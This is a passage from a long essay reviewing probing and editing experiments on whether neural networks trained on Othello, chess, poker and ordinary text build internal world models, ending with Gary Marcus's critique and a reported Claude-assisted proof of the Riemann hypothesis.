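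P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

As an illustration, suppose someone starts with even odds on H and thinks that E had a 95% chance if H is true. If Othello is so well suited to world models that E had an 80% chance even if H is false, the finding raises the probability of H only to 54%. If E had just a 20% chance if H is false, the finding raises it to 83%. So the easier it is to learn a world model in Othello compared with text, the less the finding supports H.

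Othello-GPT would have to resemble text-trained models more closely to support the claim that they have a general model of the world than to support the claim that some of them keep track of some situations.

### How Othello differs from text

Othello is deterministic, its board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and nothing outside the game affects them. A network can record the state of the whole board, but none could record everything people write about. This difference is a strong objection to inferring from Othello-GPT that a model trained on text has a complete world model, but a weaker objection to inferring partial ones, since a recipe or a short story may involve only a few objects.

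The moves also fix the board completely, and the board is all that a network needs to predict the next move. Kenneth Li calls the board a "sufficient statistic" in his essay in The Gradient. Text leaves much of the situation it describes open. "Anna put the bottle in her bag" does not settle how big the bottle is or what it contains. Even someone who knew these details couldn't say what the next word would be, because that also depends on the writer's style and purpose. Keeping track of the situation therefore improves predictions less in text, and methods that need less computation may do nearly as well. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the generalising claim. It is less serious for passages where the situation matters a lot. If Anna then leaves the bag on a train, a model that has kept track of the bottle can better predict a later sentence about where the bottle is.

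Millions of random legal games are unusually good data for getting a network to represent the board, because they cover a wide variety of positions and contain nothing to learn except the rules. Writers of ordinary text repeat themselves and favour certain subjects, so a language model can often predict a common phrase without representing what it is about. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games represented the board much less accurately, which suggests that the kind of training data matters.

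A move in Othello is an action, so playing D3 puts a disc on D3, and a list of moves contains only moves that were made. A sentence is often a report, which may be false, vague or fictional, and this weakens the link between predicting text and modelling the world. But text-trained models also have an advantage, because text often includes explicit statements of the kind of information Othello-GPT had to infer. A list of moves doesn't include which discs flipped, while books and websites contain rules, descriptions and corrections of other people's mistakes.

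Nanda suspects that Othello-GPT has more weights than it needs to perform well, whereas language models always have too few. A network with spare weights can hold a detailed record of the board, but in a text-trained model such a record would compete for space with everything else the model has to learn. However, a shortage of space might also favour one general model over thousands of local rules, so it is unclear whether this difference makes such a record more or less likely in a language model.

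Researchers also know the true state of the board, which lets them prove much more about what a network has learned, though it doesn't change what the network learns. Nobody can label everything that a text describes, so failing to find a world model in a text-trained model is only weak evidence that it lacks one.

The result is more impressive because Othello discs change colour, which, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, makes the board harder to work out from the moves than in chess. Many facts in a story change less often than the discs do, and the text usually mentions the changes. If a network can learn to track discs whose flips are not recorded in the moves, it should also be able to learn to track the location of a bottle in a story.

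### Games that people played

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human chess games instead of random games. He suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had done badly because it had too few games, so he used about 120 times as many. The networks received each game as text, one character at a time, and predicted the next character. The larger network had 16 layers and 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

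Linear probes correctly identified a square's contents 99.6% of the time, choosing among 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six kinds of piece for either player). Probes on an untrained network were right about 75% of the time. Karvonen then found a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal record by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece. He left the list of moves unchanged and sampled five new moves.

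| 16-layer network | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece deleted from the record | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The edit did more than stop the network from moving the deleted piece. That alone would let it pass much of this test, because most other moves remain legal. But in the table, 92.0% of the moves were legal without the piece and only 85.4% with it, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. An example would be moving a queen to the square where the missing pawn had stood.

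The chess results also support the earlier suggestion that Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the board and the predicted moves because they probed only the last layer. At that layer, the changes to the activations that most affected the board probe were almost at right angles to those that most affected the next move. When Karvonen edited only the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. Editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely more than the 41.0% with no edit.

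Human games contain information about the players as well as the board. A probe distinguished weak players' games from strong players' games with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 69% on an untrained network. Karvonen averaged the activations over games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe had classified nearly all such openings as played by weak players, so the network was apparently predicting poor moves because poor moves had come before. A model trained on text may likewise need to represent the writer as well as the subject.

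These results show that a network can learn a usable representation of the board from human games, and they make it more likely that the Othello model trained on championship games had too little data. They don't prove it, because chess is a different game and its board is easier to track. A cleaner test would use 16 million human games of Othello.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tested a network trained on five million Othello games in which each simulated player favoured one corner and chose the available move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes and edits of the network's board representation still worked. A probe also identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on a network trained on unbiased games, because a player who favours a corner leaves more discs near it. Edits to the favoured corner worked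 only partly and disturbed the board representation. Features of a text are often correlated in this way, so an accurate probe may be detecting a correlated feature instead of the one it is meant to detect.

### Hidden cards and false statements

When the sequence does not settle the state of the world, a good predictor has to spread its bets. If h is the history so far and z is a possible hidden state, the probability of the next token x is

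p(x | h) = Σ_z p(x | z, h) p(z | h).

In Othello, one board has a probability of 1, so the sum has a single term. *Emergent World Beliefs* examines poker, where the sum has many terms because players can't see each other's cards. The researchers trained a network on over two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe did so with about 80%. Another probe estimated a player's chance of winning, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.59 with those from simulations, which means they accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

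The second result is more relevant, because winning depends on cards that the player cannot see, but it is much weaker than any of the Othello results. Both kinds of information were easiest to read in the earliest layers, where the network had done the least processing, so the nonlinear probes may have computed some of it themselves from the visible cards. The chess and Othello networks provide much better evidence, because editing their records of the board changed the predicted moves as intended.

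*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines training on sequences that include false statements. Each training example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each. Usually both attributes are correct, but in a small share of examples both are random. A network that infers from the first pair whether an example is truthful can predict the second attribute better. Next-token prediction can therefore reward a network for tracking whether its source is reliable.

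*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments with contradictory training data in which networks of every size tested failed to filter out a single coherent false rule. The networks failed to filter out false material when it was consistent or easy to learn. A model trained on text might therefore accurately model its sources' false description of the world. Othello-GPT could not make this kind of mistake, because every game in its data followed the real rules.

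### Several sets of rules in one network

Text also comes from many processes. A novel, a news report and a computer program follow different rules, and a model has to infer which ones apply. *MetaOthello* reproduces part of this problem by training networks on equal mixtures of two Othello variants, with 20 million games of each.

| Variant | What differs from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip |
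| DelFlank | The starting position is different, a player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs leave the board |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled |

The networks did not build a separate model for each variant. Researchers could steer predictions in one variant almost as well with the other variant's probe as with its own. For Iago, they also found a single rotation that converted the activations for an ordinary game into those for the same game with scrambled names. When they applied it at any layer but the last, the network predicted the right moves under their scrambled names.

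NoMidFlip creates a harder problem, because it differs from the ordinary game only when a move traps three or more discs in a line. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network's representations of the two boards differed most on squares where the two games' boards were most likely to differ. The researchers traced the choice between the two sets of rules to a few components in the fourth and fifth layers. For lists that were legal in both games, they compared the probability the network gave to next moves legal only in the ordinary game with the probability it gave to those legal only in NoMidFlip. The ordinary game's share was 48%, and editing those components could raise it to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

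With DelFlank, the network mostly represented only one of the boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves, so a longer list of moves that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%.

The study found that a network trained on a mixture of games can share what the games have in common. This answers one objection to the generalising claim, that such a network would have to divide its capacity among many separate worlds. However, the DelFlank result suggests that a network may stop tracking a possibility that is legal but very improbable, and texts describe many improbable situations. The researchers also tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, each with exact rules, while the rules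 behind ordinary text are far more numerous and mostly unstated.

### Language models retrained on Othello

The study of seven language models that The Decoder reported is Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained two versions of each model on Othello, one already trained on text and one not. With the full synthetic data, error rates fell below 0.1% for all 14, but with less data, the versions already trained on text usually did worse. The table gives error rates after 200,000 synthetic games.

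| Model | No previous training on text | Previous training on text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| Bart | 14.2% | 24.4% |
| T5 | 15.7% | 32.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 21.2% | 45.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 16.9% | 33.4% |
| Mistral | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.1% | 23.4% |

Across the four smaller amounts of synthetic data, the version pretrained on text did worse in 24 of 28 comparisons. If these models had learned a general skill of tracking hidden states from text, one might expect the pretraining to have helped. This is mild evidence against such a skill, but it does little to show whether the models represent the things that texts describe. The models had to learn a vocabulary of 60 square names, so they probably could not use anything they had read about Othello.

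The results also support Karvonen's suspicion about the amount of data. Models with no previous training on text made illegal moves 3.6% to 5.7% of the time after training on roughly 110,000 human games, a lower rate than the table shows for 200,000 random games. By this measure, human games are no harder to learn from than random ones, although a model can often produce a legal move just by choosing a popular one.

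Yuan and Søgaard's boldest claim is that the models achieve up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". Their method compares the activations of two models at the same points in a game. If F₁ and F₂ are the two sets of activations, it looks for a linear map W that makes

‖WF₁ − F₂‖

as small as possible. The score is the average cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the second model's own, which is 100% if they point in exactly the same direction. In the supervised version, the method learns W from matching positions in 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version it has no matching pairs. A separate network tries to tell which model a set of activations came from, and the method adjusts W to make that difficult before refining the result.

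The score therefore measures how similar two models are, not the share of squares that a model connects to the right place on a board. The unsupervised scores listed range from 72.6%, for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, to 97.2%, for Bart and Mistral. These models had trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on synthetic games still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. A high score also doesn't show that either model represents the board, since two identical tables of move frequencies would score 100% even though neither records the position of any disc.

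Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, whom they read as claiming that a model with only one kind of data cannot answer questions about pictures. But aligning two models of moves only connects form with other form. In Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, adding a second octopus that tapped the same cable and sorted the words in the same way would not help either one recognise a coconut.

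A counterexample would need data other than moves. Researchers could train one network on lists of moves and another only on photographs of Othello boards, align the two without any paired examples, and check whether "C3" is matched to the right square. Because of the symmetry described earlier, even a perfect method could only narrow the answer to four layouts that fit random games equally well. Narrowing it to those four would count against the claim about pictures, but not against Bender and Koller's claim about meaning.

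Yuan and Søgaard have better evidence that the models learned how the squares are arranged. In their examples, the square that the model represented most similarly to its preferred move was next to that move on the board. This supports the existence claim for more kinds of network, including some with billions of weights, but it adds little to the generalising claim.

### What would strengthen or weaken the generalising claim

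Each of these studies relaxes only one or two conditions. The moves in Karvonen's chess games still determine the board, and the poker hands came from a simple simulation. The generalising claim would be stronger if a network still built and used a record of the situation when several conditions changed together, for instance when information was hidden, reports were unreliable and the network had little spare capacity, and weaker if such records disappeared as soon as a simpler method could predict nearly as well.

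Knowing why world models form would also help researchers predict where to find them. Nanda guesses that text-trained models form them sometimes, but only where they reduce prediction errors enough to justify the capacity they use and the model is large enough to have that capacity. If he is right, researchers should find them for situations that come up often and that shortcuts handle badly. Finding them there and not elsewhere would support both his explanation and a limited form of the generalising claim.

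Isolated mistakes by a text-trained model are weaker evidence against a world model than they may seem. Nanda expects any world model to be one mechanism among many, so it should be easy to find a prompt that triggers a different mechanism and produces an answer that contradicts the world model. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because they too may come from a different mechanism. Melanie Mitchell suggests in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that heuristics may also explain the success of networks trained on chess and mazes. The most direct way to test whether the Othello-GPT findings generalise to text-trained models is to repeat the probes and edits on those models.

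## Evidence of world models in language models trained on text

In a dispute about text-trained models, experiments on those models should count for more than equally thorough experiments on Othello-GPT. To be as thorough as the Othello work, an experiment has to identify a representation that researchers can read and change, and show that it affects the model's output.

### Beakers, cities and dates

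Before the Othello paper, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had both read and edited language models' activations in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, which they presented as an empirical response to arguments like Bender and Koller's. (The first author is Belinda Li, not Kenneth Li.) They took BART and T5, two models that had learned from ordinary text by restoring damaged passages, and trained them further on instructions for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids. Each text gives the starting contents of several beakers but not what they contain later.

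A linear probe on T5 read the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers correctly, a modest improvement over the 62.7% expected from assuming that nothing had changed. In text adventure games, the probe got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state. The probe did much worse on networks that had received only the further training, without first being trained on ordinary text, so most of this ability came from the earlier training.

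To test whether the models used the information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote one text that ends by emptying the first beaker and another that ends by emptying the second. They copied the second beaker's activations from the second text's run into the first text's run, creating a combination neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. After this edit, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the unedited runs. The study therefore meets the Othello standard, though less cleanly, because the probe recovered a complete game situation only 53.8% of the time. Li, Nye and Andreas also point out that their situations are far simpler than the coconut catapult.

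Other early work looked for lasting knowledge about the world instead of the situation in one text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) cites a study by Patel and Pavlick as evidence that models' representations reflect some of the structure of space and colour. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of real places by running about 40,000 place names through Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and training linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but only 36% for places within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

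Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could still predict latitude by learning a value for each country. To check this, they trained probes on data that left out one country and tested them on places there. Their measure of error, which is 0.5 for random guesses, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

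Another objection to the map is that counts of neighbouring words already contain a rough one. The same objection lies behind the "learned" condition in the 2025 definition of a world model. It is also unclear how the models use the map. Gurnee and Tegmark report simple interventions on individual neurons, and the results of the coordinate edits by Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, have other possible explanations. A stricter test would change the model's internal location for Paris to somewhere in Brazil and check whether its answers about distances, neighbours and time zones all changed to match.

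### Following a series of rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how language models keep track of changes, using a task that resembles a shell game. A model receives up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and must give the resulting order after each one. Many other tracking problems, including following any process with a finite number of states, can be converted into the five-object version.

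They trained several models on this task, most of which had already learned from text. None seemed to carry out the rearrangements one at a time. Instead, they appeared to combine neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, using the fact that

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

Each layer can double the number of rearrangements combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements (2⁷ = 128). Some models used this method throughout. Others first computed whether the final order was an odd or even number of swaps from the starting order, which rules out half the possibilities, and then used a similar method to choose among the rest.

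The evidence came from probes and edits. In the edits, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer to see whether the original answer came back. The length they had to restore grew exponentially with the depth of the layer, as the method of combining neighbours predicts. This matters for the dispute over Othello-GPT's local rules because it is evidence that a transformer can learn an orderly parallel method where step-by-step updating would need too many layers. However, the method was not fully general, since the models were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences but much less accurate beyond it.

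As in the Othello work, Li, Guo and Andreas could read the state from inside the models and edit it to change their output. But their study provides little evidence about what models learn from text. The models had to output the state after every step, so finding it inside them is unsurprising. Under the 2025 definition, the models' internal record of the state is not emergent. The study leaves open whether models use the same methods for situations described in language.

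*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the form of training matters a great deal here. It turns the rearrangement task into next-token prediction on texts that imitate a programming session, in which commands rearrange the values of variables and occasional print commands reveal some of the results. Transformers failed at this version, while some recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, did very well. Ordinary text is closer to this version, because writers mention the state of things only now and then. However, transformers do not always fail to track state when trained this way, since they learn to track the board in Othello from next-token prediction alone.

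### Rewriting a family tree

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, October 2026) comes closest to repeating the Othello experiments on text. Qin, Cohen and Reddy tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with between 0.6 billion and about 70 billion weights. They gave the models no extra training and no worked examples. A typical prompt states that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asks how Alice and Carol are related. Other prompts concern age, biological interactions and membership of the same group, making 14 settings in all. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually inferred the unstated relation, and could still do so when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

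The researchers then recombined activations from different prompts. In one experiment, a second prompt stated that Daisy has a daughter, Eve, and that Eve has a daughter, Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of "Beth" in the prompt about Alice's family with those for the first mention of "Eve". The expected answer depends on what those activations contain.

| What the activations might store | Who is Eve's mother? | Is Carol Eve's daughter? |
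|---|---|---|
| A fact attached to the name, such as "has mother Daisy" | Daisy | No |
| The order of the words, or two unconnected statements | Alice | No |
| Each person's role in the whole family | Alice | Yes |
| Result of the experiment | Alice | Yes |

Only the third account fits, because Eve took Beth's place in the family and Beth's daughter became Eve's, even though the activations for Beth's name in the second statement were unchanged. The models had therefore combined the two statements into one structure and stored separately who filled each place in it.

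If the two kinds of information are separate, it should be possible to change one by simple addition. Let a(n, r) be the activations for name n in role r. Qin and colleagues proposed that

a(n, r) ≈ u(n) + v(r),

where u depends only on the name and v only on the role. Subtracting the activations for one name in two different roles then removes the name and leaves the difference between the roles. The researchers calculated this difference from one set of names, added it to the activations for one person in a new family and subtracted it from those for another. In most settings, the models answered as if those two people had changed places. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of edit to flip an Othello disc.

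A further experiment tested whether the models work out each person's position relative to the others as they process a text. The researchers wrote two prompts that both end by stating that Beth has a daughter, Carol. In the first, Beth is Alice's daughter, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the second, Beth is Alice's mother, so Carol is Alice's sister. The researchers copied the activations for the end of the second prompt into the first. If the model had already computed Carol's position relative to Alice, it should treat her as a sister. Mostly it still treated her as a granddaughter, which suggests that the models store individual links and combine them when a question requires it. There were exceptions, mainly in the family trees, where the answers moved towards "sister".

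Editing can also make the models' record inconsistent. In a transformer, later positions look up information from earlier ones through keys, which determine which positions they draw from, and values, which determine what information they receive. Qin and colleagues found a small set of these key-value pairs that lead from a name to a role and another set that lead from a role to a name. When they edited only the second set for Alice, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers. A drawn family tree could not contain this inconsistency, because the same line shows both relationships.

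These experiments meet the Othello standard in models that learned mainly from text and had no training on the task. The researchers inferred what the activations contain from the effects of transplanting them, not from a trained probe, which could have computed the answer itself. But each prompt had only three people and two relationships, with every link stated outright. Combining stated links is easier than what Othello-GPT does, because it has to work out flips that are not listed in the moves. The study is good evidence against the claim that text-trained models have nothing but patterns among words, but much weaker evidence that they can keep an accurate record of a long and changing situation.

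### Layouts that models represent but fail to use

A model can also contain a representation without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid of 16 or 25 squares. They gave four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families a list of the words along a random walk over the grid. They also arranged words in lines and listed random pairs of neighbours. As a model read more of the list, its activations for the words came to reflect the hidden layout, with neighbouring words closer together. Earlier researchers had found the same effect.

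The models could usually continue the walk with a word from a neighbouring square. But they often failed when the walk was in a user's message and the next word had to come in their reply, a few formatting tokens later. The layout was at least as clear in the activations in the second case, so the models represented the layout but were not using it.

Lepori and colleagues then set a harder task. After the walk, they gave the model examples that paired each word with the word two squares below it, and asked it to complete a new pair. The open-weight models did badly on most versions. Their best results, about 40%, were on the smaller grid, where a random guess among the 16 words would be right about 6% of the time. They also scored about 40% when the rule was to move only one square, but a model could score 33% on that version by picking any word that had followed the given one in the walk.

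When the researchers gave the coordinates of every word, some of the models scored over 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The layout was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words during the walk, as if the models had partly lost it by the time the task required it. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". Their evidence for this is indirect because they did not edit the activations, but their results show why a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model uses a representation. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama 2 might also go unused for many questions.

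The difference from the family trees may come from how the models store relations. A model can find a grandmother from individual links. To find the word two squares down, it has to know which links point in the same direction, and the walk doesn't include that information. If models rely mostly on links between pairs and seldom build a usable overall layout, they should do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models both tasks.

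Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better than the open-weight ones on lines but failed almost completely on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost always right. Because outside researchers cannot access these models' activations, Lepori and colleagues could only ask the models to describe the hidden structure. The Gemini models usually recognised a grid. All four models date from 2025, and the study does not show how their much stronger successors would do.

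Behavioural studies of other spatial tasks found similarly uneven performance. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested several models on small mazes. Its project page, *SpatialBench*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5-by-5 mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but 34% when it showed the maze as a visual grid. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none without written reasoning and 78% with it. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports that models handle local details of a described scene well but have trouble keeping the whole scene consistent, and that explicit spatial reasoning helps considerably.

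Such results don't establish whether a model has an internal map, just as the 2024 seating puzzles didn't. A person might also solve a maze more easily from one description than from another. But written reasoning helps models, and this complicates the search for world models because part of the map may be in the text a model writes. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model might revise its map as it writes. Anyone who looked only at the activations for the original prompt would then miss part of the map.

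### Marcus and the illegal chess moves

The best-known sceptical argument based on language models' behaviour comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he argues that language models lack world models and that this explains many of their errors. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. An ordinary chess program has one, because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move.

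Marcus uses chess because the rules are fixed and a large model has almost certainly read them many times, along with records of a great many games. He expects a model without an internal representation of the board to play well in the opening, where it can repeat common sequences, and to lose track of the game later, when most positions are new. His examples fit this. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from attack. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher reported that he could force o3 into an illegal move after as few as four moves.

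These failures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 may play differently.

They also don't show what was missing. The taxi network made illegal turns despite having an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found that in 24% of its illegal turns, the correct intersection was still the most active one, but weaker traces of other intersections influenced the choice of turn. They also found that the network separately records the direction of its destination. When they removed this information, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Representing the streets and reaching a destination therefore depend on different parts of the network, and either can fail without the other.

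That network trained on routes, so it can't explain why ChatGPT made an illegal move, but it shows that inferring a missing world model from illegal moves is unreliable. Supporting that inference for chess would require examining a text-trained model's activations during a game and finding no usable representation of the board at the moment of the error.

Marcus's argument also concerns whether a model's knowledge is explicit. He complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores everything it knows about a character called Mr Thompson. This was a fair description of what researchers could do with a long story. The work on family trees now comes close to finding such a place for very short stories. Qin and colleagues located the few keys and values that connect a name to its role and edited them with predictable results. They describe the models as approximating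 a classical symbol-processing machine, the kind of system that Marcus thinks language models should contain.

Marcus accepts Othello as the only solid case he has seen of a generative system reliably keeping and using a full model of even modest complexity, and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found such a model in a more complicated game. Karvonen's chess network, published the year before, is a counterexample because it learned only from game records and used its internal board to choose moves. If a small transformer can do this, ChatGPT's illegal moves in 2025 cannot have been due to a general inability of transformers to represent a chessboard.

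Marcus's strongest argument is about reliability. A record that works for two sentences but fails for twenty, or that depends on how the prompt presents a maze, is not the stable, updatable representation he asks for. On this point, the studies of text-trained models support him more than they support Ng, who had "little doubt" that such models build world models. The studies do not support Marcus's broader claim about language models that "Everything that they do is through mimicry", because editing the models' internal records of beakers and families changed the output in ways that the text alone cannot explain.

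### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can show

If language models only imitate, there should be limits to what they can do. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, having found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

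The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against claim (c) from the earlier discussion of the critics, at least where it predicts that a system built on patterns in text will fail at long and unfamiliar reasoning. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so there was none in the training data to repeat. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Claude therefore did not produce the proof alone, but the result is still far beyond what anyone would expect from haphazard stitching.

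A critic can still call finding a proof a very powerful kind of pattern-matching, and the proof doesn't rule this out. But if pattern-matching can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it places no obvious limit on what a model can do. The critic can then no longer cite how language models work as a reason to expect them to fail at a given task.

The proof is much weaker evidence about claim (a), that the models build no representation of what lies behind the words. Lean checks that each step follows by the rules, and it would accept the same proof from any source, including an enormous search that happened to succeed. It is reasonable to guess that a system needs some internal record of the mathematical objects involved to find such a proof, and this should make claim (a) less likely. But people could have made similar guesses about chess before anyone looked inside a network, when the same legal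 moves could have come from an internal representation of the board or from shortcuts. To find out what Claude represents when it works on a proof, researchers would need to read those representations, edit them and see whether the next steps change accordingly.

Claim (b), that whatever the models represent is not meaning, is unaffected. Lean can check a proof without access to what its symbols stand for, so a correct proof is no evidence that the system that produced it has such access. Bender and Koller could add that their argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Claude has had other training, and a system that can run Lean learns whether its attempts succeed, which is more than the octopus could learn from the cable. Mathematics is also a difficult test for meaning because nobody can point to a prime number as they can to a coconut. Philosophers disagree about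 what connects even a mathematician's words to numbers, so there is no agreed connection that a critic could show Claude lacks.
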